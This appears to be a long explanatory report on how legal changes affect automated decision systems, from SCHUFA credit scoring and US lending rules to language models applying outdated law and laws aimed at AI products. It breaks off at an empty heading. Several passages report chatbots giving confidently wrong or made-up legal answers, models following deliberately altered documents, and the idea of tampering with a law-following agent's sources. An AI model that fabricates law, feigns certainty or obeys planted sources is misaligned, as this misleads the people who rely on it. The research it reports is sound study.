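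The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score had a significant effect because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where it was too low.

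The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it hadn't made a decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Under Article 22, such a decision is illegal unless a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Germany had a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it met the last condition, because the law regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

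The main legal problem in the ruling was how banks used SCHUFA's scores, and SCHUFA's engineers couldn't fix that by retraining the model. The court found no fault with the statistics. The same model could have lawfully kept producing the same scores if banks had relied on them less, or if Germany had passed a better law.

### What Germany changed

Lenders could respond by changing their procedures. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advised them to be careful about refusing people automatically for a low score. A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 should consider other factors, record how much weight each one had and perhaps involve a person. Lenders don't usually publish their procedures, so it is hard to know how many have changed them.

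German courts disagreed about how to tell whether a score had been decisive. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive because companies pay for it, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). The court awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted specific evidence about the individual refusal, which a rejected applicant may find hard to get.

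The government drafted a new scoring law within two months of the ruling, but the coalition collapsed before parliament passed it. The version that parliament approved on 17 April 2026 is largely the same, according to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament. The new section, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, was set to take effect on 20 November 2026, almost three years after the ruling. Some of its provisions cover the model, and others cover the procedure around it.

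| What § 37a requires | What has to change |
|---|---|
| No use of addresses, age, gender, names, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health | Model |
| Every fact used must demonstrably help to predict the behaviour, under a recognised statistical method | Model |
| On request, the agency explains the data, the criteria, the most important weights and what the score means, and names its recipients | Procedure |
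| The agency keeps the information needed for that explanation for a year | Procedure |
| A person can contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide | Procedure |

The old law had banned only scores based exclusively on address data, so an agency could comply by adding one other fact. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the final text, gives this loophole as a reason for the complete ban. Bitkom (2026), which represents the digital industry, objected to the lack of exceptions. In committee, the far-right AfD party argued that lenders could offer better terms to applicants who agree to the use of forbidden data, since § 37a leaves the GDPR's exception for consent in place. That is a fair point, although a court might not regard consent as free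 if the alternative is a worse loan.

The committee thought the one-off cost of checking and adapting data and processes would be negligible because only about a dozen firms produce such scores. SCHUFA's change of model suggests that this is optimistic for the firms' customers.

*The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas) describes the new score that SCHUFA launched on 17 March 2026. The score awards points for each of 12 criteria, so people can add up their own score. The six industry scores it is replacing used more than 250 criteria between them. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) reports that SCHUFA traces the reform to 2022, before the CJEU's ruling, so the ruling can't be the only reason for it.

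SCHUFA had planned to launch the score in late 2025 but postponed it until enough companies had converted their processes. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA reports that about 25% of companies use it and expects 50% to do so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they switch, and SCHUFA is giving customers until the end of 2028. Until then, a person may see a clear explanation of a score that their bank didn't use. The committee's text has no matching exemption for the old scores, so from 20 November the old scores must also leave out the forbidden data.

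Changing the model can also change someone's rating when their behaviour hasn't changed. The Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) reproduces a question to the government in which opposition members of parliament cited reports of this.

The new score may also have a proxy problem. Its criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account and oldest credit card, and young people can't have had either for long. That may still be lawful, since a long record of managing an account is probably informative in itself, but age will affect the result despite the ban on using it. SCHUFA's originally published criteria also included how long a person had lived at their current address, and courts may have to decide whether that is "address data".

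### The explanation owed

The SCHUFA ruling gave more people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but did not settle how detailed that information had to be. The question arose in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

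An agency therefore has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) doesn't require the agency to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't be an adequate explanation. It might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

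The words "actually applied" matter when an agency keeps updating its model. Suppose it refuses someone in January, retrains the model in March and receives a request for an explanation in May. Describing the May model would be wrong, so the agency has to know which version produced the January score and which data it used. That makes § 37a's duty to keep information for a year more important than it looks. Companies told the German committee that they had sometimes kept such data for a much shorter time.

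OQ's own case ended in late 2025, more than seven years after she complained. The Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA's explanation had been insufficient and that the regulator must act, according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reported that SCHUFA had given her standard lists of the kinds of data it uses.

Others may find it harder to get an explanation. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside four judgments about SCHUFA's duty to explain its scores and sent the cases back to Dresden, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof, according to Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026). Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has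 held that the right to an explanation applies only if an automated decision was actually made.

Tying the right to a decision follows the wording of the GDPR, but it means that people can demand an explanation only after a score has harmed them, which is the complaint in the title of Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) ("transparency only when it hurts"). It also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what each bank does. If a bank starts giving real weight to income and savings, SCHUFA may no longer owe that bank's applicants an explanation under Article 22, even though SCHUFA's model hasn't changed. On its face, § 37a avoids this by letting anyone with a score ask how the agency calculated it.

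### American rules that changed back

German law became steadily stricter, while American regulators introduced rules for lenders and then withdrew them. In January 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule to remove medical bills from credit reports. It expected the rule to raise the scores of people with medical bills on their reports by an average of 20 points. After the change of government, the CFPB sided with the industry groups that had sued to stop the rule. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas cancelled the entire rule before it took effect.

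Much of the industry had already changed. In 2022 and 2023 the three large credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts that were paid, less than a year old or below $500. VantageScore, a company that makes credit scores, removed all medical debt from its 3.0 and 4.0 models. The Texas ruling didn't require the bureaus or VantageScore to reverse these changes. Many lenders still use older scores from VantageScore's rival FICO, which count larger unpaid medical debts. Whether an unpaid hospital bill lowers someone's score therefore depends partly on which scoring model the lender uses.

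Deleting medical debt records at the credit bureau has an advantage over changing models one by one because it affects every lender on the same day, even one that uses a 20-year-old scoring model. The old model still has a weight for medical debt, but the weight has no effect if the report contains no such debt. Deletion doesn't remove proxies for medical debt, however, such as the card debt of someone who paid the hospital with a credit card.

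Fair-lending law has changed in a way that directly affects proxies. A lender can break it by treating people differently because of race or sex. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could also be liable for a neutral practice that harmed one group more, unless the practice served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet in a less harmful way. If the forbidden input in the invented example had been race instead of age, deleting it would have addressed the charge of different treatment, but the 90% refusal rate would still have raised a question of disparate impact.

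In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. In July the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from its equal-credit rules, and it finalized the change in 2026. The federal housing department has also changed course, adopting a disparate-impact rule in 2013, weakening it in 2020 and restoring the earlier version in 2023.

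Lenders that had taken the old rule seriously compared many versions of a model and looked for one that was nearly as accurate but refused fewer people from protected groups. The new federal rule permits more than the old one did, so they can legally keep using such a model, and it does not lag behind the law. They may not run the same search the next time they retrain, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, since lenders rarely disclose which versions they rejected.

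Lenders still have good reasons to test their models for disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't repeal a statute. States also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts that its automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The system had used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which can be a proxy for race. A national lender may find it simpler to build one model for the strictest state than to revise its model whenever federal policy changes.

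### Zombie predictions

A reform can also make a model inaccurate even if it bans none of the model's inputs. American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, based on what happened to earlier defendants. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used, is a short table of points that researchers derived from about 750,000 cases.

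Many states and cities adopted such tools while they were reforming bail. They reduced the use of cash bail and introduced help such as text reminders of court dates. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, argue that a tool trained on cases from before these reforms will make "zombie predictions", which overstate defendants' risk because they don't account for the effect of the new help. These predictions may keep people in jail whom the reforms were meant to release.

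Suppose 30% of past defendants with a certain score missed a court date, and reminders reduce missed dates by 21%. The true risk is now

0.30 × (1 − 0.21) = 23.7%,

but the tool still gives 30%. If judges usually detain people above 25%, they will detain this group because of a problem that the reminders have partly solved.

The 21% comes from an experiment in New York City. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text reminders reduced missed court dates by that amount among people with a court summons. This is strong evidence that one part of the mechanism works, but the summonses were for minor offences, and the effect could be different for people facing serious charges.

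Evidence about whole reforms is much weaker. New Jersey almost abolished cash bail in January 2017 and adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Its courts reported that defendants' appearance rate fell from 92.7% in 2014 to 89.4% in 2017, and that the share charged with a new serious offence rose from 12.7% to 13.7%. The state was releasing more people, some of them probably higher-risk, so these figures don't refute Koepke and Robinson, but they don't suggest that risk fell. A proper test would compare people with the same score before and after a reform. Their argument is more convincing for reforms that give defendants practical help than for those that only change who gets released.

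### Is recalibration enough?

A court can recalibrate the tool using results from after the reform. If 23.7% of the people in the 30% group now miss a court date, the court changes the group's label to match. This takes little work and doesn't change the model. It works well if the reform reduces everyone's risk in roughly the same proportion, since the tool will still rank people correctly.

Reforms often help some people much more than others, though. Imagine 200 defendants, each with a 30% predicted risk of missing court. Half of them tend to forget their court dates, and reminders cut their risk to 15%. The other half miss court for different reasons and stay at 30%. The new average is 22.5%, so the recalibrated tool gives everyone that number. It overstates the risk of the forgetful group by half and understates the risk of the others. The court needs a new model to separate the two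 groups, and probably information the old one never used.

Recalibration also needs data on outcomes that may not exist. If judges detain everyone with the highest scores, the court can't learn whether any of those people would have appeared, and the tool's estimate for them stays at its old level. Even for people who are released, the court must wait months for their cases to finish. Recalibration is still worth doing as soon as the data allow, because a roughly correct estimate is better than one known to be out of date. In the meantime, a court could change its procedure by raising the score at which the tool recommends detention, which requires no new data.

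Credit scores could develop the same fault. The German law that introduced § 37a also requires lenders, from 20 November 2026, to make ordinary consumer loans only if the borrower is likely to be able to repay. It extends credit checks to "buy now, pay later" purchases, which had mostly not been subject to them. If the stricter checks prevent many unaffordable loans, people who do get credit should default less often than earlier borrowers with the same score. A model trained on the earlier loans would then overstate the new borrowers' risk, and SCHUFA won't be able to measure by how much until those borrowers have had time to default.

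## Language models and superseded law

Large language models learn from past text, including much outdated law, so they can apply the wrong version of a law in two ways.

A language model may apply a repealed rule because the repeal came after its knowledge cutoff. It may also apply today's rule to events that an older rule governs, as in a dispute over a 2016 tax bill. Giving the model newer text helps with the first error but can make the second more likely.

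### An email to a landlord

Prior and colleagues tested both errors on German law. In one question, a tenant receives notice to leave on 10 February 2025, can't find another home and emails the landlord an objection on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, since the German Civil Code required an objection in writing. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", which includes email. A model that had learned only the old rule would wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

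Another question concerns a traffic stop on 3 March 2017. A police officer suspected the driver was drunk and ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful at the time. An amendment in August 2017 allowed the police to order such samples themselves, so a model that applies the current rule would incorrectly answer that the order was lawful.

The researchers drew on six German statutes covering private law, criminal procedure, tax, building and commerce. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of its past statutes, so they took the old versions from a private website. Software picked amended provisions at random, and the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that each amendment had changed something substantial, such as a deadline or an amount. They then used Gemini to write a case that included a date, and the correct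 answer.

Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the 697 questions that Gemini produced and kept 312. They rejected questions where the amendment had changed only the wording, where both versions of the law led to the same result, or where Gemini's answer was legally wrong. Of the questions kept, 115 depend on an amendment from after 1 November 2024, which is later than the cutoffs of the two models tested. Another 113 depend on the older version of a single provision, and the remaining 84 combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

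Each model answered in four settings:

- From memory, with no documents.
- With web search. Most of the models decided for themselves whether to search and what for.
- With date-filtered retrieval by similarity. Software found the date in the question and discarded every version of the law that wasn't in force on that date. It then gave the model the provisions whose text was closest in meaning to the question.
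- With date-filtered retrieval by table of contents. The software filtered by date in the same way, but the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

Another Gemini model marked the answers. A legal expert separately marked 192 of them and mostly agreed with the model's marks. The table shows the share of the 115 post-cutoff questions on which each model earned full marks.

| | Memory | Web search | Filtered, by similarity | Filtered, by contents |
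|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.1: version of the law | 14% | 17% | 75% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.1: reasoning | 0% | 3% | 50% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: version of the law | 5% | 56% | 70% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: reasoning | 0% | 17% | 51% | 50% |

ChatGPT's 40% score from memory is little evidence that it knew the current law. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. A model that carefully applied the old law would do worse than guessing, because the reviewers kept only questions where the old and new versions lead to different results. Working from memory, neither model gave a fully correct explanation for any of the 115 questions.

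With filtered retrieval, the models reached the right outcome in more than four out of five cases, but only about half of their answers earned full marks for reasoning. That standard is strict, and both models averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical answer was mostly sound but incomplete. A lawyer who plans to reuse the reasoning in a court document should care about the gaps, even if the tenant does not.

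For the questions about older events, the researchers used three models that were newer at the time. On questions with one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with filtered retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 50% from memory and 73% with filtered retrieval, but only 47% with web search. DeepSeek v3.2 gained much less from filtering, rising from 37% to between 44% and 50%, which suggests that having the right text helps only as far as the model can apply it.

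### Why filtering by date matters

The old and new versions of the tenancy rule differ by a few words, so a search for text about tenants' objections will rate them almost equally relevant. Without a date filter, retrieval may return either version or both. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of their questions, accuracy fell substantially, although they give no figure.

Search tools also tend to favour recent material. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which language models ranked passages higher when they were given later dates, even though the content was unchanged. This preference is useful when searching for news but harmful in a dispute about events in 2012. In the German test, the web search setting did markedly worse on events before late October 2014 than on later ones, while the other settings showed no significant difference.

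The filter relies on finding a date in the question, but users often write "last spring" or give no date. A case may also contain several dates. If the landlord had sent the notice in December 2024 and the tenant had replied in January 2025, the software would need a rule for which event determined the applicable version of the law. A transition provision might supply that rule, but somebody has to read the provision and record the rule for each amendment.

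The dates in the collection also have to be right, because the model probably won't detect errors in them. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 71% correctly from memory and 98% when it had the real documents. When the researchers altered dates, scope and other details in the documents to point to a wrong answer, Gemini's score fell to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though its instructions allowed it to disregard misleading text.

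The models that benefited most from genuine documents were generally easier to mislead. Llama 3.1, a small model, scored only 68% with the real documents but still scored 32% with the altered ones. The documents were altered deliberately to mislead the models, so an ordinary filing mistake should do less damage. But a repealed statute looks just as official as a current one, so if a clerk entered the wrong end date for it, the model would have no reason to doubt it.

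### Overruled judgments and older reforms

It is harder to tell when a judgment stopped being good law than when a statute did, because a later court may overrule the judgment, sometimes in one passage of a very long opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of each later decision (median length about 17,600 words) and asked which case it had overruled.

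Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Some answers were incomplete, such as one that listed only one of the two earlier decisions overruled by *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Other answers included a case that the opinion merely discussed, or a made-up case.

The knowledge cutoff can't explain these errors, since the answer was in the text. The best models also didn't confuse the order of events. When asked the reverse question, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly said no every time. GPT-5 did worse when the decisions were older. It identified 82% of the overruled cases when the later decision dated from 1954 or after, but only 35% when it dated from before 1882, although that group had just 17 cases.

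A legal research tool that stores judgments without marking which have been overruled may treat an overruled case as good law. Commercial legal databases attach warnings to such cases, and a retrieval system could pass the warning to the model along with the judgment. This is much more reliable than relying on the model to find the later opinion and interpret it correctly.

Language models can still get a change in law wrong when it is old and well documented. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, the Indian audit mentioned earlier, tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI through their consumer apps in early 2026. All three did worst on the 2018 reform, which made court orders to carry out a contract the normal remedy, with exceptions. Indian courts previously had discretion over whether to grant such orders.

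The paper suggests that the volume of older judgments may have outweighed the reform in the models' training. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Each chatbot got only one more problem right on the ten about damages and contract terms, which the paper treats as established law, than on the ten about the reform. The reform problems may simply have been a little harder.

The audit's confidence results are more worrying. Each chatbot rated its certainty from 1 to 10. Across all 60 problems, Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers and rated every one of them 9 or 10. Perplexity gave those ratings to nine of its 14 wrong answers, and ChatGPT to four of its seven. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings.

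One problem depended on whether the reform applied to contracts signed before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, but withdrew that judgment in late 2024, leaving the question open. Meta AI's answer presented the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. In another case, Perplexity, which searches the web for its answers, gave a made-up seven-day period where the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

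Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-6's results on US tax forms suggest that newer models apply a text they are given far more accurately. A model with a later cutoff may also answer the tenant's question correctly from memory. But it can't recall an amendment that takes effect after its cutoff, however well it reasons.

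### What each remedy does overnight

Suppose a parliament changes the tenancy rule one evening, with effect from the next morning.

| Remedy | The next morning | Questions about older events |
|---|---|---|
| Date-filtered retrieval | Works once someone has added the new text and its start date | Old version remains available |
| Web search | Depends on which pages the search finds | Search may return the current rule instead |
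| Further training | No effect until the developer trains and releases a new version | Model may lose the older law |
| Editing stored facts | Possible quickly, with side effects | Wrong if the edit simply replaces the old rule |
| Refusing to answer | Works if the operator or model knows which questions to refuse | Can continue as before |

Date-filtered retrieval comes closest to an immediate fix. For a few urgent changes, an operator could also write the new rule into the model's standing instructions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that updates of this kind may cost far less than retraining. Writing rules into the instructions becomes impractical when hundreds of them change, and each rule still needs its start date.

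Further training is slow, but some researchers have found ways to keep it from erasing old law. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small additional component when new legal texts start to differ from earlier ones. To answer a question, it uses the component that best suits the period the question concerns. It still cannot respond to an amendment until its training data includes texts containing the new law.

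When a single rule changes, editing the stored fact can cause the side effects described earlier, and it also overwrites the old version, which is still needed for questions about earlier events. If an engineer replaced "in writing" with "text form", the model would get the current rule right but give the wrong answer about an email sent in December 2024. The edit would have to teach the model both rules and the date that separates them.

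To refuse a question, a model must detect that its information may be out of date. ChatGPT-5.1 answered all 115 post-cutoff questions from memory, despite instructions to decline if it lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22, but most of its answers to the rest were wrong or incomplete.

Zhang and colleagues' study shows what more caution can achieve. They also asked the models directly whether one named case had overruled another. The correct answer was always yes, but the models could answer "unknown".

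| | Yes | No | Unknown | Correct when it gave a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 | 95% |

GPT-5 answered more questions correctly but gave 11 times as many wrong answers. For someone facing eviction, "unknown" is usually better than a wrong answer, because it prompts them to ask someone who can check. But a tool that declines to answer more than half the time may not be worth running.

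An operator could instead have ordinary code refuse every question about events after the cutoff. That would have caught all 115 of the German questions. But most provisions don't change in a given year. If one question in 50 in normal use depended on an amended provision, the code would turn away 49 other people for each one it protected from an outdated answer. A provider can also block particular answers, and courts and legislatures sometimes require this.

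### New York's business chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot online for more than two years, although reporters had shown early on that it misstated the law. The city launched it as a pilot in October 2023 to help business owners deal with government, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). The chatbot was part of a portal called MyCity and ran on a language model through Microsoft's cloud platform.

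Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* reported in April 2024 that the city's chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the rate had risen to $16 that year. The chatbot also told shop owners they could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020, three years before the chatbot existed. When Entrepreneur tried it a day later, the city had corrected some of the answers reporters had criticised, but those two were still wrong.

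Some of the other mistakes had nothing to do with a recent change in law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which had long been illegal. Outsiders can't tell whether the $15 figure came from the model's training or from an old page that the software retrieved. Either way, that error was easy to prevent. A minimum wage is a single number with a start date, so the city could have kept it in a dated table and had ordinary code insert it into the answer.

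The city relied heavily on warnings instead. THE CITY (2024) reported that the city now described the chatbot on its page as "a beta product" and told users to check its answers against the links it provided. Later the city improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take. The warnings left business owners to do the legal research that the chatbot was supposed to save them, and didn't shorten the lag, because the chatbot kept giving the old rule.

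In March 2025 New York City expanded its chatbot to cover government services in general. That December, the city comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in testing and didn't consistently give accurate answers. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and said he would close it to save money. It was offline by 4 February 2026.

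### Agents that follow the law

An AI agent can use a computer to send messages, buy things or write software, so it may act on its own mistakes about the law, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to act on them.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. The researchers think this matters most in government, because an agent built only to obey would carry out unlawful orders that human officials sometimes refuse, and because legal immunities often protect governments from being sued afterwards.

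The proposal would also place legal duties on the agents themselves. In a critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation, because the agents would have duties without the full rights of a legal person. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at an August 2025 workshop, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

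Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal constraints into code before deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, since models can read statutes in ordinary language and search for current law. They expect future agents to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* contrasts law with the rulebooks that AI companies currently write for their own models with little public involvement. At least in democracies, the public has a say in how laws are made and changed. When a legislature amends a statute, the standard an agent has to meet changes "automatically".

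That is true of the standard, since a developer who instructs an agent to obey German law doesn't have to rewrite the instruction when the tenancy rule changes. But the agent can obey only the version of the law that it knows or finds. In the German test, models relying on memory alone never reasoned fully correctly about new law, and those using web search, the method O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, still got many outcomes wrong. Filtered retrieval did much better because people had collected every version of each statute and recorded its dates. *Legal Alignment* lists part of this problem, absorbing frequent legal changes, as an open technical challenge.

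Relying on a collection also creates a new way to misuse an agent. Most of the models that Molfetta and colleagues tested followed the altered documents, so an official who wanted a law-following agent to do something illegal might tamper with its legal sources instead of giving it an illegal order. The government agents that are the proposal's main focus would need strict control over who can edit those sources, and a record of every edit.

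Even an up-to-date legal text has to be interpreted. Australia's employment department knew that "must" had become "may" and still misunderstood what the change required. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models can also disagree about a rule. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and had five other models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

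Many of those rules are vaguer than a typical statute. One requires a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which should cause more disputes than a rule about the form of a tenant's objection. The models agreed more often when the researchers told them how to interpret a rule, for example to read it narrowly or consider its purpose. Rewriting the ambiguous rules also helped. A developer could use the same methods to make an agent more consistent, but a court might later choose a different reading. Until a court decides, agents from two companies could both try to follow a new amendment and do opposite things.

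The proposal is easier to defend for the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues care about most. The basic prohibitions on theft, fraud and bribery change slowly, so an agent that learned them years ago will seldom be badly out of date. Human officials also miss amendments and disagree about them. Benefit limits, filing deadlines and formal requirements are harder, because they change often and the facts of a case don't show that they have changed. Consulting a lawyer would help with these, but only if the agent recognised that it needed one, and it could not learn from the tenant's email that the rule had changed seven weeks earlier.

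## Court orders and new laws aimed at AI products

A court or regulator may object to an AI product itself because of who uses it, what it produces or what data its developer trained it on. Giving the model the latest statute doesn't help in these cases, so the company has to find something else it can change in time.

### What a company can change

The table orders the options roughly by how long the company needs to have a working, lawful product again. The times are estimates for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

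| Change | Time needed | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a feature or a region | Hours to days | The whole model, and access for anyone who can disguise their location |
| Age check | Days for a self-declared birthday, months for a reliable check | The same product for adults and for children who get past the check |
| Output filter | Days to weeks | A model that can still produce the material if a request evades the filter |
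| System instructions | Minutes to write, days to test | A model that may not always follow them |
| Further training | Weeks | Much of what the model learned earlier, often in recoverable form |
| Retraining without certain data | Months | Copies of the old model |
| Deleting the model | Minutes for the file, months for a replacement | Copies that other people hold |

The order isn't strict, since a programmer can write a new instruction faster than an age check. Deletion comes last because the company must then either build another product or go without one.

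### Blocking a country or a state

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The regulator's concerns included false information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age filter on a service meant for users over 13, according to its final decision on the case (Garante Privacy, 2024). OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

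The regulator then announced in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* that it would suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes by 30 April. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI's changes were all outside the model. It had added a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and a request for new users' date of birth. It also offered to erase false information about a person, but told the regulator that correcting it was technically impossible at the time.

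The block was easy to get around. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading censorship rose. Together, these results make it likely that the programmers had gone back to ChatGPT, though the recovery alone doesn't prove it.

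Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law on AI therapy on 1 August 2025 (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). It took effect immediately (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025), so companies had no transition period. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in Illinois, and they may use AI for administrative and supporting work but not to make therapeutic decisions. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Baker Donelson).

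Ash, an app whose maker had marketed it as the first AI designed for therapy, soon blocked people in Illinois. AEI quotes its message to them, which said the state was still working out its policy and "in the meantime, we've decided not to operate in Illinois." Another app, Earkick, stayed but changed the description of its chatbot on its website from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care", the Associated Press reported that September. The new wording may matter legally, because Baker Donelson warns that describing a product as "therapist-like" could count as offering AI therapy, but it doesn't change what the chatbot tells a distressed user.

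### Age checks, filters and instructions

California chose to regulate rather than ban companion chatbots, which use language models to simulate a friend or partner. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and its main duties took effect 80 days later, on 1 January 2026. Annual reports to the state start in July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

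Companies can meet most of these duties without retraining their models. Where users might otherwise be misled, companies must tell them that they are talking to an AI, which a banner on the screen can do. Companies also need a protocol for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. This usually requires a second program that checks the conversation for warning signs. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A hand-coded timer is a simple way to do this, and it is more reliable than a system instruction because language models don't track time dependably.

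The words "knows to be a minor" in SB 243 weaken a company's incentive to learn its users' ages. A company that never asks knows of fewer minors and so has fewer duties. It also risks lawsuits, because the law lets people who are harmed sue for damages. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) gives that risk as the reason to comply promptly.

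Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, went much further than the law required. On 29 October 2025, 16 days after SB 243 was signed, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November and introduce age checks. Families were already suing the company over harm to teenagers, and it cited press reports and questions from regulators, so the law was at most one reason. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate from people's behaviour whether they were under 18, and gave those it judged to be minors a more restricted ChatGPT. Such estimates will miss some minors and restrict some adults, who then have to prove their age.

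OpenAI also tried further training. In late October 2025, it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement, but complying with a rule that forbids a particular reply altogether requires something more reliable, so companies tend to use a filter as well as training.

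### When the law objects to what the model has learned

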